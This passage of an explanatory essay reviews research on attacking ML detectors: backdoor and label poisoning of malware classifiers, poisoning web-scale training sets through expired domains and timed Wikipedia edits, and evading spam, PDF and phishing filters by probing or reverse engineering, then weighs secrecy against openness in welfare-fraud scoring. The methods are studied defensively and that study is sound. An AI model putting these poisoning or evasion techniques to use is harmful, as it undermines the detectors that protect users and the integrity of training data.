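Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) designed an attack for this situation in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. The attacker gives many harmless programs the same combination of feature values and uploads them. The antivirus products correctly label the programs harmless, and a classifier that trains on enough of them learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then gives malware the same combination, and the classifier lets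 it through.

Researchers call this a backdoor, and the combination of values its trigger. A backdoor can work for any file the attacker can add the trigger to, whereas some other poisoning attacks, such as StingRay, are meant to get one chosen item misclassified.

The attacker has to choose a trigger from thousands of features. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, the method that divides a detector's score among the features of an item. Adding up a feature's SHAP values over many files shows how much influence it has on the classifier. They tested two ways of turning this information into a trigger:

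- The independent strategy takes the most influential features and gives each one a value that is rare or that says little about whether a file is malicious. A small amount of poison can then change what the classifier learns about the combination.
- The combined strategy picks the feature value that most strongly suggests harmless software, discards all files without it, and repeats the search among the rest. The resulting combination already occurs in real harmless programs, so the planted files don't stand out.

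The main test used EMBER, a public dataset that describes Windows programs by 2,351 features. Its training set has 600,000 labelled files. The attacker added 6,000 poisoned files, equal to 1% of the training set, with a trigger of only eight features. A classifier made of decision trees then caught fewer than 3% of the malicious files with the trigger. It had caught all of them before the attack. A neural network was harder to poison and needed a larger trigger. It still caught about 5% of the malicious files with a 32-feature trigger, and less than 1% with a 128-feature trigger.

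The operator would have had trouble noticing the attack, because the decision-tree classifier's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average and its false alarm rate hardly rose.

Since a real attacker can't edit every feature, Severi and colleagues also built a tool that could reliably change 17 of the features in Windows files. With this limit, an attacker needed about twice as much poison to do comparable damage to the decision-tree classifier. When they checked whether the altered programs still worked, the harmless ones all kept their label, but only 61% to 66% of the malware kept its malicious behaviour.

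### What the attacker needed to know

The attacker in these experiments computed the explanations using the classifier itself, a surrogate model, or the classifier's answers to probes. The operator didn't publish any. An attacker who had only a surrogate but could edit any feature cut the decision-tree classifier's accuracy on marked malware by about 82%. When the attacker could edit only 17 features, a surrogate attack left the two classifiers catching 55% and 57% of the marked malware. Using probes instead left the decision-tree classifier catching 45%, but computing SHAP values this way was slow.

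An attacker who knew the type of model but had only 20% of the training data also did almost as well as one who had all of it. Accuracy on marked malware differed by about 4 percentage points.

All of these attackers knew which features the classifier measured. Severi and colleagues call this a limitation of their attack, but note that an attacker could guess many of the features from the structure of program files. Keeping the feature list secret would therefore protect an operator more than publishing it and keeping only the weights secret. Publishing explanations would save an attacker some work, since with enough of them the attacker could estimate which features have the most influence without building a surrogate.

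The choice of trigger also affects how well defences work. Severi and colleagues tested Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector that looks for training files that differ from the rest. Applied to the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 poisoned files made with the independent strategy, but also removed more than 11,000 harmless files. Against the combined strategy, it found only 204 poisoned files in the decision-tree test and 175 in the neural-network test. However, these better-hidden triggers worked less well on the decision-tree classifier, which still caught 83% of the marked malware before any defence, compared with 56% to 59% for the independent strategy.

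### Poisoning through the labels

In the backdoor attack, the antivirus products labelled every file correctly. Wrong labels can do more damage. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) trained classifiers on malware that automated tools had altered to avoid detection. At first, 26.1% of the altered malware got past their classifier. They then added more altered malware, equal to 0.5% of the training data, and labelled all of it as harmless. After retraining, 92.8% got past.

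With correct labels, the same kind of training data made the classifier better at catching altered malware. An attacker who plants files without knowing how the operator will label them may therefore strengthen the detector. Košťál and Jureček assigned the wrong labels themselves to simulate another classifier's mistakes, and their dataset contained many similar files. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to other detectors. In a more varied dataset, 72.9% of altered malware got past the classifier even before the poisoning.

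An attacker can also cause the wrong labels. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a September preprint, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited a difference between antivirus products, which often look for short, specific patterns in a file, and learned detectors, which measure properties of larger parts of it. A small change can therefore reverse an antivirus verdict but barely affect the features a learned detector measures. If the detector's developers then train it on the changed file with the wrong label, it learns the wrong answer about the original.

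Yang and colleagues tested this with 13 antivirus products and eight detectors that measured very different kinds of features. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and planted up to 100 altered files for each. On average, 92.08% of the targets then got the wrong verdict. The files planted for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data, and those for all 60 targets made up 3.7%. The best of six defences reduced the average success rate to 82%.

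The attacker knew nothing about the eight detectors, including their features, so keeping the detectors secret would not have prevented the attack. This is strong evidence against relying on secrecy about the model. But the attacker did test altered files on the antivirus products to see how they would be labeled, and could expect developers to use such labels because many do. The system was vulnerable through the source of its labels, which the detector's operator often doesn't control.

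The experiment also assumed that developers would collect the planted files. Real developers may remove near-duplicates, check where files came from, or scan them again later, and Yang and colleagues didn't test how well the attack would work against these measures. They tested part of the attack on VirusTotal, a public service that runs about 70 antivirus products. Altering harmless files raised their average number of detections from zero to 25.9, enough for many dataset builders to label them as malware. Altering malware lowered its average from 52.4 to 29.4, still far too many for a harmless label. So far, there is better evidence that attackers can cause false alarms through such a service than that they can get malware past a detector.

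### Poisoning through the collection schedule

The way an operator collects data can also help an attacker, even one who knows nothing about the model. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied public datasets that developers use to train image and language models. Many image datasets are too large or too legally sensitive for their makers to distribute the pictures, so the makers publish a list of links and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from the original websites.

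Some of those websites no longer exist, and anyone can buy their expired addresses. The new owner can then serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for no more than $60 a year. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought a few addresses from each of ten, served no pictures, and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

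To measure the possible harm, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In one test, they tried to make a safety filter for explicit images flag a particular picture. They succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the altered images made up only 0.00025% of the dataset. The attacker couldn't change the captions but could use the public list to choose images whose captions already suited the attack.

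Wikipedia is an example of how a known schedule can help an attacker. Developers train language models on complete copies of the encyclopedia. Its operators make these copies on fixed dates, going through the articles in a documented order. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if someone vandalizes an article shortly before it is copied, the change stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about an hour when each English article would be copied, and they estimated that an attacker could get malicious changes into 6.5% of the articles.

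The 6.5% figure is an estimate from past edits, since Carlini and colleagues didn't change any articles. It leaves out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which they expected would keep a real attacker well below that figure. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned two of the image datasets by buying addresses, and found none.

Secrecy is one possible remedy for the Wikipedia problem. Carlini and colleagues calculate that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them if attackers didn't keep repeating their edits. But Wikipedia could instead keep its schedule public and hold each copy back for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. Editors would then catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay.

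The remedy for the image datasets requires more disclosure. Their makers can publish a digital fingerprint of each original picture, and developers can discard any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include these fingerprints. However, websites often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons, and the check discards those pictures too. In one dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints.

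### When more poison makes an attack less successful

Analysts can't check every new file, so some operators use a second program, called a drift detector, to find files that differ from the training data. Analysts inspect the most unusual ones, and the operator adds them to the next training set. To benefit from poisoning in this setup, an attacker must get malware past the classifier without the drift detector selecting it for inspection.

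*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) tested backdoor attacks on a malware classifier with and without a drift detector. The attacker knew the features and 10% of the training data, and used surrogate models. Against the classifier alone, the attack succeeded 87% to 100% of the time when the attacker could make the largest permitted changes to the files. With a drift detector added, planting more files sometimes lowered the success rate.

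This happened with drift detectors that use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features from that list. The planted files have to stay distinguishable from one another, but there is limited room near the typical harmless files. As the number of planted files grows, training moves them further from the typical harmless files, and malware with the same trigger starts to look unusual.

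The effect depends on the size of the network. In one test with a small autoencoder, increasing the number of planted files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the marked malware's average distance from typical harmless files. With a larger autoencoder and the same kind of surrogate, the distance fell slightly.

An attacker who doesn't know about the drift detector, or doesn't know its size, could therefore plant too many files. Knowing the detector's general type isn't always enough to avoid this. In a test on Android apps, attackers who used an autoencoder as their surrogate did much worse than those who imitated the ordinary classifier, because their method pushed the planted files into the already crowded part of the autoencoder's space. Yang, Lie and Papernot didn't compare attackers who knew the drift detector's exact design with those who had to guess it, so their results don't measure how much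 an operator would gain by keeping it secret.

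## The case against relying on secrecy: what attackers learn without being told

Attackers can learn about a detector even if its operator doesn't publish how it works, and many of the attacks described so far worked without the weights. Some researchers conclude that operators should assume the design will become known and build a detector that works anyway.

The argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published six rules for military ciphers. The second is that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Enemies capture equipment and bribe staff, and an army that relies on a secret design may have to replace the whole system each time this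 happens. If only the key is secret, the army can just change the key.

Applying the principle to detectors means judging them by how well they work against someone who knows the design, and counting any remaining secrecy as a bonus. It doesn't require operators to publish anything.

### A detector has no obvious key

The comparison with ciphers has limits. A cipher's key is short and random, and knowing the old key doesn't help an attacker guess the new one. A detector's weights are the nearest equivalent, but an operator can't choose them at random without ruining the detector's accuracy. They come from the training data, so retraining on similar mail produces similar weights. After retraining, "prize" will probably still raise the toy filter's score, because spammers still use the word.

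Partial knowledge is also more useful against a detector than against a cipher. Someone who knows half the digits of a good cipher's key still can't read the message. But adding nine words strongly associated with legitimate email was enough to get half of the blocked spam past Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy filter.

Cryptographers also advise keeping secret whatever is easiest to change. In the toy filter, that is the threshold, which the operator can change without retraining. But the operator can't lower it far without blocking honest mail. A threshold of 1.5 would also block the accountant's note, which scores 1.7.

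A detector also has to respond to items from strangers, who can often see the result. A spammer with an account at the recipients' email provider can check whether a message arrived in the inbox.

### Learning from probes

Suppose the sender of the toy message that scored 4.5 knows the filter's five words and whether each raises or lowers the score, but not the weights. As before, adding a word takes 1 unit of effort and removing one takes 3. The sender can try edits in order of increasing effort until a message gets through.

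The first six attempts all fail: adding "meeting", adding "invoice", adding both, and removing each of the other three words on its own. The option with the next lowest cost, 4, is to remove one word and add another. Three of the six such pairs work, so trying them in random order takes 1.75 attempts on average. The sender therefore needs an average of 7.75 submissions, while a sender who knows the weights needs one to find a disguise with the same cost.

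This method would take far too long against a filter with thousands of words. Lowd and Meek looked for faster methods that use only the filter's decisions, "spam" or "not spam". Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then changes features of the blocked message one at a time until it matches the accepted one. At some point the decision must flip, which shows that the feature just changed affects the score. The direction of the change shows whether that feature raises or lowers it.

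If features can take any value, the attacker can then estimate all the weights. Starting with a message just below the threshold, the attacker raises or lowers one feature until the decision flips, then does the same with each of the others. If two extra links have the same effect as four extra exclamation marks, a link has twice the weight of an exclamation mark. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of probes this takes grows at a manageable rate with the number of features. The attacker then picks the feature with the most weight relative to how much they mind changing it, and changes it enough to evade the detector.

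Features that are either present or absent, like the words in the toy filter, are harder to measure. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether such a feature can ever affect the decision is as hard as subset-sum, the problem of determining whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. No known method solves every case of that problem quickly.

But the attacker only needs to find a message that gets through with few edits, which doesn't require knowing the weights. Lowd and Meek's method for these features starts from a message the filter accepts and moves it back towards the one the attacker wants to send. The attacker undoes single edits as long as the filter still accepts the message, then tries to replace two edits with one.

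Here is how it might go on the toy filter. The attacker starts with an accepted message that contains "meeting" and "invoice" but none of the other three words:

1. Putting back "prize" gives a score of 0.0, and the filter accepts the message.
2. Putting back "transfer" as well gives 1.5, which also passes.
3. Putting back "urgent" gives 2.5, so the filter flags the message and the attacker leaves the word out.
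4. Taking out "meeting" gives 2.7. The attacker keeps the word.
5. Taking out "invoice" instead gives 2.3. The attacker keeps that word too.
6. The message now differs from the original by three edits. The attacker tries restoring "urgent", dropping "meeting" and removing "prize", which replaces two edits with one. This gives 1.7, and the filter accepts it.

The result is one of the disguises that need the fewest edits. Finding it took six probes, three of which the filter flagged. Lowd and Meek proved that, if every edit counts equally, this method always finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of edits.

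They tested it on the two filters they had trained on Hotmail users' messages. The attacker could use either 23,000 dictionary words or the 1,000 English words most common in the training data. They did 1,000 runs for each filter and word list, and the table gives the medians.

| Filter and word list | Words changed | Cost above the optimum | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 14% | 261,000 |
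| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 11% | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 17% | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 11% | 10,000 |

Even in the worst run, the disguise took only 50% more words than the optimum. Knowing the weights would therefore have saved an attacker a few words per message and thousands of probes.

The medians leave out failed runs. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum-entropy runs, the attack could not start because no swap of words in the message body changed the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek expected a real attacker to get around this by starting from a different pair of messages. They did not determine whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful after the operator retrains it.

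### Copying a detector through its answers

An attacker can also use probes to build a surrogate model. If the toy filter returned scores, five one-word messages would be enough to copy it.

If the filter returned only decisions, the attacker could submit all 32 combinations of the five words. The attacker could then predict what the filter would do with any message, but would still not know the exact weights, since slightly different weights could produce the same 32 decisions. With hundreds of thousands of features, there are far too many combinations to try, so the attacker would instead submit a sample of items, record the decisions, and train a surrogate on them.

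A surrogate trained this way needs examples of what the detector flags as well as what it accepts. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the attacker must therefore submit a number of items that get flagged, and may lose accounts doing so. They didn't measure how many.

An attacker can avoid this by training the surrogate on public data with labels from elsewhere, but the resulting attacks don't always transfer, and success rates vary widely between detectors.

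### Searching with little knowledge of the features

Lowd and Meek's attacker knew many of the words the filter used. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) of the University of Virginia tested whether an attacker could evade a detector with only a rough idea of its features. Their program, EvadeML, searches for ways to disguise malicious PDF files by making random changes to a file and keeping the most promising versions.

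EvadeML represents a PDF as a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts. It creates up to 48 versions of a file by deleting objects at random or inserting or substituting objects from harmless PDFs. It opens each version in an isolated virtual machine to check that the malicious code still works, and gets the detector's score for it. It discards broken versions, makes further changes to those the detector scores as least malicious, and repeats this for up to 20 generations. If a series of changes gets one file past the detector, it tries the same series on others.

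Xu and colleagues used 500 malicious files and two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees, and the researchers used an open-source reconstruction of it. Hidost checks which of 6,087 possible paths appear in a PDF's tree of objects. Its designers built it to resist evasion and reported that their strongest attack raised the number of malicious files it missed from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

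EvadeML found disguises that got all 500 malicious PDFs past both detectors. The search against PDFrate took about a week on an ordinary desktop computer. Inserting a single page from a harmless PDF was enough to get 155 of the files past PDFrate. In another example, inserting a few pages lowered a file's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, though the malicious code was unchanged.

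The attack did depend on favourable conditions. The attacker saw exact scores and could submit as many versions as necessary. Xu and colleagues ran both detectors on their own computer, so no operator was watching for suspicious files or reacting to them. The attacker also knew that the detectors looked at the structure of PDFs, and this knowledge determined the kind of changes EvadeML made.

The 500 files were also a small part of the original collection of 10,980. Most dropped out because they did nothing malicious in the particular virtual machine the researchers used. Of the 1,384 that remained, Hidost missed 882 without any disguise.

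Xu and colleagues attribute the detectors' failure to the features they used. Both detectors had learned superficial differences between the harmless and malicious files in their training data. An attacker can change how many pages or fonts a file has without affecting what the malicious code does. Hiding such features may delay an attacker, but a detector designed on Kerckhoffs's principle would need features that malware can't easily do without.

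### Taking the detector apart

Some operators have to give attackers a copy of the detector. A phishing filter in a web browser, for example, runs on every user's computer, so anyone can install the browser and examine the filter.

Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, did this in 2016 with the filter in Google's Chrome browser, which had more than a billion users. The filter worked much like the toy filter. It had 2,130 rules, most of them based on one to four features, such as words on the page or parts of its address. It calculated

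x = first rule's weight + sum of (weight × product of feature values) for the other rules

score = eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ)

and treated a page as suspicious if the score was 0.5 or more, which is the same as x being 0 or more.

Google tried to keep the features secret. The browser stored each feature's name as a hash, a code that can't be directly converted back into the name. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether the codes match. Liang and colleagues hashed words from public collections and identified 815 of the 1,009 features within about twelve hours. This gave them the full content of 1,807 rules, or 84.8% of the total, and part of another 196. They could read the weights directly from the browser's memory.

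They then altered 100 real phishing pages by adding features that lowered the score or removing ones that raised it. All 100 got past the filter. Chrome asked Google's servers to check a page only if the filter on the user's computer found it suspicious, so these pages also avoided the second check.

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* that Google retrains this filter every day on the previous three months of data. This is about as close as an operator can come to regularly changing a cipher's key. Retraining may make stolen weights out of date, but Lei and colleagues found that attackers didn't need them. They tested an attacker who knew the rules and weights, one who knew only the rules, and one who knew neither but could see each page's score. All three succeeded every time, in less than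 a second per page on average, and the altered pages looked and worked the same. Like EvadeML, the attacks that lacked the weights relied on unlimited probes, which an attacker can get by running the filter on their own computer.

Antivirus products face the same problem. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber studied a Cylance product that used a learned model to recognize malware. They reported that adding text from a harmless program to malicious files could make the product accept them, much as adding words common in legitimate email can get spam past a filter.

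Outsiders can also obtain the hardware itself. UC San Diego reports that researchers bought a government-surplus airport scanner on eBay and tested it in a laboratory. They found that, despite years of secrecy, the machine could not resist attackers who study it and adapt. Changes to screening procedures could reduce the scanner's blind spots but not eliminate them. The researchers recommended independent public testing.

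Attackers can also learn how a detector works from the engineers who built it, who may change jobs, talk carelessly or take a bribe. The risk grows with the number of people who know. Retraining can make a former employee's knowledge of the weights out of date, but what they know about the features and the source of the labels usually stays true for longer, because replacing those would mean redesigning the detector.

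### Finding out who gets through

An attacker with several items to choose from may not need to change any of them if the detector already misses one. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) used this idea to criticize a system that US airports introduced in 1999, which selected passengers for extra screening by comparing information about them with a secret profile. Passengers could tell when they had been selected because staff searched their bags or asked them questions. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that a terrorist group could send its members on harmless trips, see which of them never got extra screening, and choose one of those for an attack. The group would learn only that this person didn't fit the profile.

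They compared the system with one that selects passengers at random, giving both enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. They assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. Random selection then catches

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

of attackers. The profiling system also selects 2% of passengers at random, and uses the profile for the other 6%. If p is the chance that the profile selects the attacker, the system catches

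0.02 × 75% + p × 75% + (0.98 − p) × 25% = 26% + p ÷ 2

If the profile selected half of all attackers, the system would catch 51% of them. If the group used harmless trips to find someone the profile never selects, the system would catch only 26%, slightly fewer than random selection would. In the simulations by Chakrabarti and Strauss, the profiling system did worse than random selection once the group required four trips without extra screening, and the profile was no use after six.

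The size of the difference depends on search success rates that Chakrabarti and Strauss chose arbitrarily. They also assumed that the profile stayed the same for long periods and that being selected on a harmless trip had no further consequences. An operator who changed the profile often, or investigated people who were selected repeatedly, would make the group's task harder.

Random selection has something like a secret key, which other detectors lack. Everyone may know that staff search 8% of passengers, but nobody can learn from earlier trips whether they will be selected on the next one. Better ordinary screening would also work even if everyone knew about it. If ordinary screening caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, the random system as a whole would catch 42.8%. Both measures follow Kerckhoffs's principle, although random selection loses the advantage a good profile has against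 attackers who don't probe the system.

### What probes cost

People who favour secrecy can reply that most of these attacks need many probes, which take time and perhaps money. If the detector flags a probe, the operator may also block the account or investigate who sent it.

Researchers usually measure this kind of attack by its total number of probes. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that they should count flagged probes separately, and propose this formula:

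cost = all probes × basic cost + flagged probes × extra cost of being flagged

In 2023, Facebook let users upload up to 1,000 photos to an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations. From published rules like these on social networks, the researchers estimated that one flagged probe sets an attacker back as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

At the lower estimate, the formula gives these costs for the toy filter, counting the finished message as a probe:

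| What the attacker does | Probes | Flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the published weights | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Works back from an accepted message | 6 | 3 | 3,006 |
| Tries the cheapest edits first | 7.75 on average | 6.75 on average | about 6,758 |

All three attackers end up with an equally cheap disguise, but the two without the weights pay thousands of times more to find it.

Most existing attacks take no account of this. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested several of them on an image classifier, it flagged between 50% and 84% of the probes. Many of these attacks repeatedly search for the boundary between a flagged version of the image and an accepted one, usually by testing the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. With 100 steps between the two versions, this takes about seven probes, and the detector flags around half of them.

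The alternative is to start from the accepted version and move one step at a time until the detector flags a probe. This can take 100 probes, but only one gets flagged. A middle option is to move ten steps at a time until the first flag, then go back and test the last ten steps one by one. This takes at most about 20 probes, with two flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues used the cautious approach against a commercial detector of sexual images. It took more probes than the ordinary version of the attack (311 compared with 225), but the detector flagged fewer of them (79 compared with 172). If each account were allowed seven violations, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The changes to the images were noticeable, but the content was still recognizable.

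Twelve accounts for one image is a cost, but perhaps not a large one for someone who can buy accounts in bulk. The estimate may also be too high, because seven violations led to only a one-day restriction, which a patient attacker could wait out. On the other hand, the commercial service didn't punish anyone for submitting sexual images, so the experiment didn't test the attack against an operator who responds to it. Some operators may also look for long series of similar items from one user, which the formula doesn't include.

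Avoiding flags can also require too many probes to be practical. Another attack by Debenedetti and colleagues, which looked for a different kind of small change, reduced flagged probes by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 while using 350 to 1,400 times as many probes in total. They doubt that attacks of this kind would be worthwhile against real security systems.

Reducing the number of probes through disclosure therefore matters most when the operator runs the detector on its own servers, returns only decisions and punishes flagged probes, and least when attackers can run a copy themselves. Publishing the rules of Chrome's phishing filter would have saved Liang and colleagues some reverse engineering and about twelve hours of guessing, but no probes that Google could have seen. Email is in between, because a spammer can send test messages to their own account, and these may look no different from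 the rest of the spam the provider blocks every day.

Failed probes can also help an operator recognize the finished attack. Lei and colleagues built a defence called Pelican, which compares the structure of each new web page with that of recently detected phishing pages. It caught all 915 disguised pages they tested, because each still resembled its original. But this works only if the original, or something like it, has already been caught. An attacker who knew the weights could disguise a new page before putting it online, and Pelican might then have nothing to compare it with.

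## The case for openness: finding errors and letting people contest decisions

Most people whose messages, claims or payments a detector scores aren't trying to get past it. In the poisoning example, the toy filter gave an accountant's honest note about an urgent transfer a score of 2.1 and blocked it. If the operator publishes nothing, the accountant may notice only that a client never replied. With the published weights, the accountant can see that "transfer" and "urgent" raised the score, and that "invoice", which appears in nearly all their mail, lowers it by only 0.4. They can then tell the operator, who might not have noticed the error because one blocked sender hardly affects the overall error rate.

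Detectors make mistakes, and openness can help correct them. People can contest a decision only if they know the reasons for it, and outsiders who examine a detector may find faults that its operator missed. This matters more when a detector flags people than when it filters email. A lost email is usually a nuisance, but a family flagged by a benefits agency may get a visit from an inspector and a demand for repayment.

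Secrecy can also protect the operator from criticism. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) point out that an agency or company may exaggerate the danger of disclosure to hide bias or to avoid paying for a better model. A detector that relies on poor evidence is often easy to fool, so its operator can truthfully say that disclosure would help people evade it. But keeping the detector secret also prevents outsiders from finding out how poor the evidence is.

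### When people can game a known rule

Operators who refuse to disclose a rule often say that people would "game the system". In Bambauer and Zarsky's *The algorithm game* (2018), gaming means changing one's behaviour to influence an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic it is supposed to measure. Cofone and Strandburg build on this definition but argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

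1. The feature is only loosely connected to what the operator wants to know.
2. People can change the feature.
3. The change is worth its cost, including the cost of any other features that must change with it.
4. The change improves the result without making the person more deserving of it.

If any condition fails, they would give little weight to the gaming objection. If all four hold, they would still compare the harm from gaming with the benefits of disclosure.

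The third condition is a comparison that each person can make:

gaming pays if: chance that the change works × value of the better decision > cost of the change

Suppose a benefit claimant would keep €600 of overpaid money by avoiding a check, and changing their affairs to look less suspicious would cost €200. If they know only which features the detector uses, and their best guess at what to change has a one-in-four chance of working, the expected gain is €150, so the change isn't worth making. If the published weights let them find a change that is certain to work, the gain is €600, which is more than the change costs.

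The fourth condition separates gaming from improvement. Someone who learns that lenders look at late payments may start paying on time just to get a loan, but they still become a safer borrower. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that fooling a detector can sometimes correct its mistakes. If the accountant writes "by Friday" instead of "urgent", the score falls to 1.1 and the legitimate note gets through.

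Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish four ways of gaming a rule. Avoidance is staying out of the rule's reach, as when a drunk driver takes a route without a police checkpoint. Altered conduct is changing the behaviour that looks suspicious, as when a drug courier who knows that last-minute cash tickets draw attention books early with a credit card. Altered input is giving false information, such as inventing a degree on a job application. Obfuscation is creating false alarms, such as by sending many innocent travellers who fit the smuggling profile so that staff have too many people to search.

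Cofone and Strandburg consider altered conduct the main danger and treat avoidance as a form of it. They argue that operators can often check false information against other records, and that recruiting many decoys costs too much. These judgments make sense when the attacker is one person who has to change their own behavior, but they apply less well to email and malware, where an attacker can produce thousands of items. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed only 101 planted messages.

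Their argument about complexity has a similar limit. They expect detectors with many features to be hard to game, because people would have to understand how the features combine and change several together. But having many features offers little protection if an attacker can freely change the few that matter most. Lowd and Meek's good-word attack needed only nine words against a filter with almost 290,000 features.

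### Age, language, income and wording

The result of the test can differ for the same feature, depending on where the operator gets the information. A benefits agency that takes a claimant's age from official records can disclose that it uses age, because the claimant can't change the recorded age. Visitors can more easily give a false age to a website that asks them to type in their date of birth.

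Disclosing a feature people can't change can still be useful to those it affects. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer who prefers tall applicants for a job restocking shelves. An applicant who is 5 feet 1 inch tall can't use this information to cheat, but can point out that short people have an advantage with the lower shelves. Similarly, older claimants could question whether their age is related to the accuracy of their claims.

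Fixed features are less safe against an organized group, which can choose a member who doesn't fit the profile, as in Chakrabarti and Strauss's airport example. If a smuggling ring learned that customs officers rarely search older travellers, it could recruit older couriers.

A score that depends on language is harder for a claimant to lower than for a spammer. A claimant who scores high because they speak the national language poorly could lower the score by learning the language, but that would take years and their ability would really have changed. A spammer can have a message translated in seconds, and it will still advertise the same product.

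Claimants can easily misstate their income when the agency relies on their word. But understating income to get a larger benefit is what the agency wants to detect, and a claimant can try it without knowing the detector's weights. The agency can make this harder by getting the figures from employers, and can then disclose that it uses income without adding much risk.

Wording often meets all four conditions. The words in a spam message are only loosely connected to what makes it spam, they are very easy to change, and adding "meeting" doesn't make the message any more honest. The objection to disclosure is weaker for words the sender needs, such as "transfer" in some frauds. For most words in a filter, though, the test favors keeping the weights secret.

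Cofone and Strandburg note that people can sometimes game a feature even when it correlates strongly with the conduct it predicts. Visits to a gang's usual meeting place may predict drug dealing very well until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves elsewhere. A feature is safer to publish if changing it would interfere with the conduct itself. Buying an airline ticket with cash at the last minute is an intermediate case. A drug courier can book early and pay by card, but doing so may make the work harder, because the drug trade works at short notice and cash leaves fewer records.

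### How authorities use the gaming argument

American police forces have justified keeping their methods secret by arguing that disclosure would help criminals evade them. Cofone and Strandburg describe an affidavit about devices that track mobile phones, in which the FBI warned that criminals who learned how the devices work could develop countermeasures and "completely disarm" the surveillance. The fear is plausible, since a criminal can switch to a disposable phone. But a spokesperson for the Baltimore County Police said that the force couldn't disclose even the legal requirements for using the equipment. Suspects can't change those requirements, and the public needs to know them to judge whether the police are complying.

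The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, uses a score to decide which tax returns to audit. It keeps both the formula and each taxpayer's score secret, whereas people can find out their credit scores. According to Cofone and Strandburg, judges have accepted that releasing the scores could help taxpayers lower them and avoid an audit.

The test gives the IRS some support. Taxpayers fill in their own returns, so someone who inflates a deduction could reduce it to a less suspicious amount. The case for secrecy is much weaker for entries that the IRS can check against employers' records, and weaker still for what the score predicts. Cofone and Strandburg say that operators should generally disclose what a score predicts, because knowing that doesn't tell anyone how to change the prediction.

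### SyRI: a ruling on a model nobody outside could check

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to combine many kinds of personal data and identify people who might be committing tax, social benefit or allowance fraud. When campaigners challenged the system in court, the government refused to explain in any useful detail how it produced its results. Without that information, people under suspicion had almost no way to challenge a decision to investigate them. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the court was not persuaded that the risk model had to stay secret.

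The Hague District Court ruled in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private and family life. It found the law insufficiently transparent and verifiable. The legal blog Rechtenadvies (2020) points out that the court didn't prohibit all such systems. The government could have continued with a better legal basis.

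Privacy First, a Dutch privacy group involved in the case, says the judgment is final because the government didn't appeal. It also says several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

The SyRI ruling supports the argument that a detector must be open before people can check it. It is weaker evidence that secrecy had hidden a faulty model, because the court based its decision on defects in the law, not on a measured error rate. The claimants had no way to tell whether SyRI had picked out the right people.

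### France publishes the weights of a benefit score

CNAF, the national fund that runs French family benefits, has used a risk score since 2010 to choose which claimants to check. For years it refused to release the score's source code. In 2023, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the code, and Amnesty International's *France* (2024) reports that these exposed discrimination against poor and marginalized people. Fifteen organizations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. By January 2026 there were 25, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), and they want the court to ban the score.

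That same month CNAF started using a new model and published its code, including all the variables and their weights. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the model flags households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. An overpayment may result from an honest mistake, so a high score isn't a prediction of fraud. Claimants can use this information to defend themselves, but it doesn't help anyone cheat.

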